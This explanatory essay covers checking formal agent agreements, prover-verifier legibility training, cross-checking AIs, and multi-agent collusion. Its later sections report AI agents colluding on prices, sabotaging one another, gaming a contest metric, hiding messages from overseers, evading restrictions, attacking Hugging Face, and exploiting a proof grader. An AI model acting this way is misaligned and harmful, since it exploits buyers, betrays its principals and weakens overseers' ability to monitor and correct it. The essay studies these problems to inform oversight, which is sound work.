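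Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using reviewed templates for common requirements. If an expert review of an escrow template costs $20,000 and a million bicycle sales use the template, the review costs two cents per sale. Each buyer then has to check only the entries, such as the bicycle, the price and the deadline. Templates help less with unusual terms, and a mistake in a template affects every deal that uses it.

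The English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment did not make people more accurate. Working out what the terms allow therefore seems harder than reading the symbols, and people who read a plain-language version still have to do it.

The translation may also differ from the formal text. Suppose an English summary says that the seller will "ship the bicycle and return the deposit within five days". The deadline could apply to both actions or only to returning the deposit. The formal text has only one of these meanings, and the buyer may assume the other. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a small test in which ChatGPT had to list the possible formal readings of five ambiguous sentences. ChatGPT found all the readings for three of the sentences, and 11 of the 14 formulas it returned were legitimate.

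An ordinary program could build the English version from fixed phrases, one for each part of the formula. It would not omit a clause, as a language model might, but its sentences could still be ambiguous. The parties would also need to agree which version prevails, because the Airlock enforces the formal one even if the English version differs.

A principal could judge examples instead of reading the rule. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a system that infers a formal rule when a person only labels example sequences of events and answers questions in plain language. For the travel budget, software could ask: "The hotel has promised to return 650 euros but has not paid yet. May the agent book another room for 690 euros today?" The family can answer without knowing any logic, and a "no" rules out the second draft of the clause.

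Finding the right examples is difficult. In a follow-up experiment at Siu and colleagues' laboratory, some of the 55 participants had to draw example paths through the grid before judging each specification. They took about twice as long as a group that only read the specifications. Those who drew paths were right 66% to 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were only two answers to choose from this time, so guessing would have given 50%. Among participants who received no feedback on their paths, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to follow.

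Software can generate examples more reliably than novices can, particularly ones that barely satisfy the terms. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) studied whether language models can write test cases for checking a specification. It also points out that this checking cannot be fully automatic, because it needs the judgement of the people the specification is for.

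### Training models to be easier to check

An AI assistant could also read the terms and point out problems. There is some evidence from other tasks that this helps. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it than people who didn't.

An assistant's explanation is less useful if the reader can't tell a good one from a bad one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The problems were school mathematics with known answers. Each round of training had two stages:

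1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, using examples that included the prover's earlier attempts to fool it.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

To test whether this also helped people, the researchers recruited 75 judges, gave them 45 seconds per solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. The researchers also trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became largely unintelligible, and OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging less optimised solutions.

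After several rounds of prover–verifier training, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those written before the training. However, the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that finding comes from a pilot study that had ten judges and may have had design flaws.

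In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) almost eliminated the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that a weaker model can check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

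Both methods need training problems with known answers. An agent's sum of hotel charges can be checked against a known answer, but a budget clause can't be checked against a family's wishes unless someone asks the family. A solution that is easy to check also may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so an agent could argue clearly that a hotel meets the contract without revealing that it chose the hotel for the commission.

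### Using one AI to check another

If one AI writes the terms and a second audits them, someone has to check the second, perhaps with a third, and so on. For proofs, this chain of checks ends at a small program that checks them and that experts can inspect. No such program exists for deciding whether the terms match what a person wants.

One reply is that each checker can be simpler than the system it checks, so the chain leads to something that people can test thoroughly. Kirchner and colleagues' results partly support this. Their method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read.

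Another approach is to have several AIs do the same work separately and compare the results. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) gave two models the same text about who could join a clinical trial. One model wrote the conditions as a formal rule. The other, without seeing this rule, wrote a program to apply the conditions. A proof checker then tested whether the program always gave the same answer as the rule. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, the program and the rule matched for 59.3% of the documents that allowed a comparison. With GPT-5.6 luna and GPT-5.4 mini, they matched for only 34.4% and directly contradicted each other for 42.7%.

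The instructions probably caused some of this disagreement, because Maji told the first model to follow the wording literally and the second to infer the clinical intent. High agreement can also be misleading. In an earlier set-up, 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt, but both models worked from the same list of facts that software had extracted from the text, so they could not read the text differently. In the later experiment, a weaker model once passed by calling the first model's rule instead of writing its own.

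Even models that work separately may make the same mistake. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Flash 30 times to specify a short programming task. Five answers were correct, but eight shared one error, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

They make the model express the same request in two different formal languages. Software cuts the sampled specifications into pieces and builds two small languages from the pieces. Both can usually express the correct rule, but its parts fit together differently in each, so the model cannot reuse the same structure. The software accepts the specification only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. On two sets of programming tasks, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best of three other methods.

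Two versions of a clause can match and still not be what the user wanted. When they differ, the difference can expose an ambiguity in the original request. If one version of the budget clause subtracts a refund as soon as it is promised and the other subtracts it only after the money arrives, software can prompt the family to clarify that case alone.

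## Agreements that people did not authorise

Agents can reach agreements that no human sees. A family can question a budget clause that somebody has shown them, but an overseer has to notice a hidden agreement before judging its terms.

Suppose three shops use agents to sell the same refurbished bicycle, which costs each shop $40. If the agents message each other and agree not to charge less than $65, they have colluded explicitly. They could also coordinate tacitly, without messages. Each agent sees that the others match every price cut, so it stops cutting, and the price stays at $65. The agents might instead arrange for the shops to share a delivery van, which lowers costs and which the owners would probably have approved.

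The owners' approval does not make an agreement acceptable, because the owners might also welcome the $65 price. Collusion is cooperation against the interests of the agents' principals, their overseers or third parties, and here the third parties are the buyers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem. The law may not help with tacit coordination, because competition law targets agreements between people (Tran and Yu, 2026, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*).

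### Why trust also helps cartels

A cartel is a group of competitors that limit competition among themselves so they can share what a monopolist would earn. Its members have the same problem as the bicycle's buyer and seller. Each shop would earn most by charging $64 while the others charge $65, but if they all keep undercutting one another, the price falls towards $40. Human cartels are fragile partly because courts will not enforce their members' promises.

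The mechanisms that let honest agents rely on each other could replace the court. The shops could submit programs like DupocBot that charge $65 if they can prove the others will too, or they could put deposits in a smart contract and forfeit them if they undercut the others. Both mechanisms work the same way whether the promise is to deliver a bicycle or to overcharge for one. Transparency made it easier for Duclaux and colleagues' programs to cooperate, and it could also make it easier for members of a cartel.

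### How agents came to coordinate on prices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

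When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed hard. The size of the markup would settle the question, but Anthropic does not report it.

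In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two agents running on DeepSeek-R1, both told to value long-run profit, settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. Firms may encourage such behaviour without intending to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically improved prompts made tacit coordination more stable, and the effect carried over to markets with different demand.

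High prices alone do not show that a cartel exists, because a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts. Tran and Yu test for this punishment by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. If two agents both charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, the other matches the whole cut by also dropping to 1.63. A firm maximising only its current-period profit would match between 29% and 44% of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment. The cut must also be unprofitable for the agent that made it.

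Of nine pricing agents that ran on prompts without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched their cuts almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions had cartel-like prices. Others reached high prices through crude rules, such as anchoring on the size of the numbers in the prompt. High prices harm consumers whatever produces them, as Keppo and colleagues argue, but the remedy depends on the cause. Making it harder to punish price cuts would weaken a cartel but do nothing about an agent that misreads its market.

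### Truces and whom they served

Anthropic also studied agents with incompatible instructions. Three copies of a Claude model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model and watched each run for four hours.

The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had first locked the others out.

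In many of the peaceful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in, all of which their principals would probably have approved of.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned in its reasoning against being seen as "metric shopping". The other two agents lost, accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions. This truce served one user at the expense of the other two, and none of them had agreed to a contest, but an overseer who only counted truces would have recorded it as a success.

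### Coordination in the 2026 incidents

Agents have also coordinated when developers meant them to work independently. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes OpenAI agents that set up a hidden message board while attacking the company Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents meant only to read the internet found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. Researchers found 18,000 posts, in which the agents pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions.

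Anderson argues that training affects which agreements agents make. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. An agent with that habit might drop its principal's task for the group's. Training agents to resist pressure from other agents carries a different risk. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and do well in business tasks, Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

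### Messages that people cannot read

An overseer who finds the agents' messages may not understand them. This problem appeared in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had two bots negotiate over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Neither bot knew what the items were worth to the other. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised bargaining for points. When both bots learned from this practice, their language drifted away from English because their scores depended only on the deal.

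Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said a bot might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, and compared this to human shorthand. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* reported that the researchers acted because they wanted bots that could talk to people, rather than out of alarm. According to Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, they let only one bot learn while its partner stayed fixed, and also kept training that bot on humanlike text.

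Models now face similar pressure because each word takes time and money to generate. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), agents invent compact notations and keep the ones that produce correct answers in the fewest tokens, whether or not a person can read them. Two bargaining agents might shorten "$55, delivered Friday, lock included" to "55FL", which an outsider could understand only by studying their earlier deals. Anderson expects training with limits on the length and number of messages to push agents toward such shorthand.

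Agents can also communicate without words. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it works, and one agent can pass these numbers directly to another. *Beyond tokens* (Yingzhuo Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods for doing this. A single token conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while the numbers behind it take up more than 40,000 bits. Many of those bits may hold nothing useful. Passing the numbers can save time and preserve doubts and alternatives that a short message would leave out.

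*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that these methods prevent a third party from reading the exchange. Even a tamper-evident log would preserve only numbers. The methods usually require access to the inside of both models, which must also have compatible designs, so one company's agents are more likely to use them than two strangers' agents bargaining over a bicycle.

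*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures some of this drift by testing how well other language models can follow a model's written reasoning. Using models as readers is cheaper than recruiting people, but a model may be able to follow text that a person can't. Agents can also hide signals in ordinary text, so a person may read fluent English and still miss part of what it communicates.

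### Required formats and outcome checks

A platform could require agents to bargain in plain language or fixed fields and reject everything else. Most people who bargained with Facebook's bots did not realise they were talking to machines, which is some evidence that training can keep bots' language readable. But fixed fields leave little room to explain why worn tyres justify a discount, and plain language is less efficient than shorthand. Neither rule prevents tacit collusion, because sellers can coordinate through their listed prices, which a marketplace has to allow.

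Overseers could also read the reasoning that agents write before they act. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices for 300 rounds in markets of two or three firms, then compared what each model said influenced its prices with what statistically predicted them. In the three-firm markets, GPT-5's account matched its behaviour best, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level, so an accurate account does not show that prices are competitive. The most collusive model openly stated its cooperative intent but gave a poor account of what drove its prices.

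Someone also has to monitor prices for signs of collusion. In Lee and Park's two-firm market, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92, so they could compare each model's prices with both. The operator of a real marketplace doesn't know every seller's costs, and might accuse bicycle shops of collusion when they had raised prices to cover higher rents.

Tran and Yu's forced price cuts give better evidence, but the overseer must be able to run copies of the agents, and the copies should behave alike when nobody forces a cut. Copies on the researchers' own system matched in 94% to 98% of calls, but copies that used OpenAI's service matched in only 23% to 45%, making the comparison noisier. How developers use the results also matters, because Anderson warns that if collusion still earns high rewards in training, adding an AI monitor may teach agents to collude less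 visibly.

### Limits on what agents know about each other

Agents find it harder to sustain high prices if they cannot see who has undercut them. Keppo and colleagues tested this and several other differences between sellers. The table shows their results as the price of a bicycle that would cost $50 in a competitive market.

| Sellers' agents | Price above competitive level | Bicycle price |
|---|---|---|
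| Two patient agents | 22% | $61.00 |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% | $55.00 |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% | $53.50 |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% | $60.50 |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% | $54.00 |
| Three patient agents | 36% | $68.00 |
| Four patient agents | 11% | $55.50 |
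| Five patient agents | 3% | $51.50 |

Restricting one agent's data removed about two-thirds of the increase. Using models of different sizes made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. Adding a third seller raised prices, and they came close to the competitive level only with five sellers. Five may not be enough when agents can talk privately. Anthropic ran games with up to eight sellers and reports no number at which collusion stopped.

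Restricting data makes trading harder for honest traders. A buyer's agent needs past prices to judge whether $65 is reasonable, and agents that know less about each other have less reason to trust an honest promise. A narrower restriction may do less harm. Idowu and colleagues describe how container shipping companies announced price increases in advance. The European Commission did not fine them, but made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. A bicycle marketplace could similarly show current prices and forbid agents from announcing future ones.

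### Leniency for reporting

Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest that platforms do the same for agents. The first agent to report a scheme and hand over its records would escape punishment and keep its earnings, and later reports would earn less. Each member of a cartel would then risk another reporting first.

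Leniency works only if there is a penalty to avoid. Because agents can change identity easily, the penalty would probably have to fall on the principal. Honest traders could also suffer, because a shop could falsely report a rival, and agents might avoid harmless cooperation such as sharing a delivery van.

Many firms have confessed in competition cases, but the evidence on agents is indirect. Google DeepMind told 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical statements without cheating. One agent found a flaw in the software that graded the proofs, and the trick spread through a shared library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 24% of the agents objected to the cheating or reported it without being asked, and 62% never noticed it. Agents could discover the cheating because the library was open to all of them, so closing it to stop the trick from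 spreading would also have stopped them from discovering it.

Most of these agents had not cheated, so they had no gains to give up by reporting. But Clark notes that some of the cheating agents also reported the flaw and suggested fixes. In the Hugging Face attack, Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. Reports are also useful only if someone reads them, and the DeepMind agents sent theirs to a feedback channel that the researchers did not check until the run was over.
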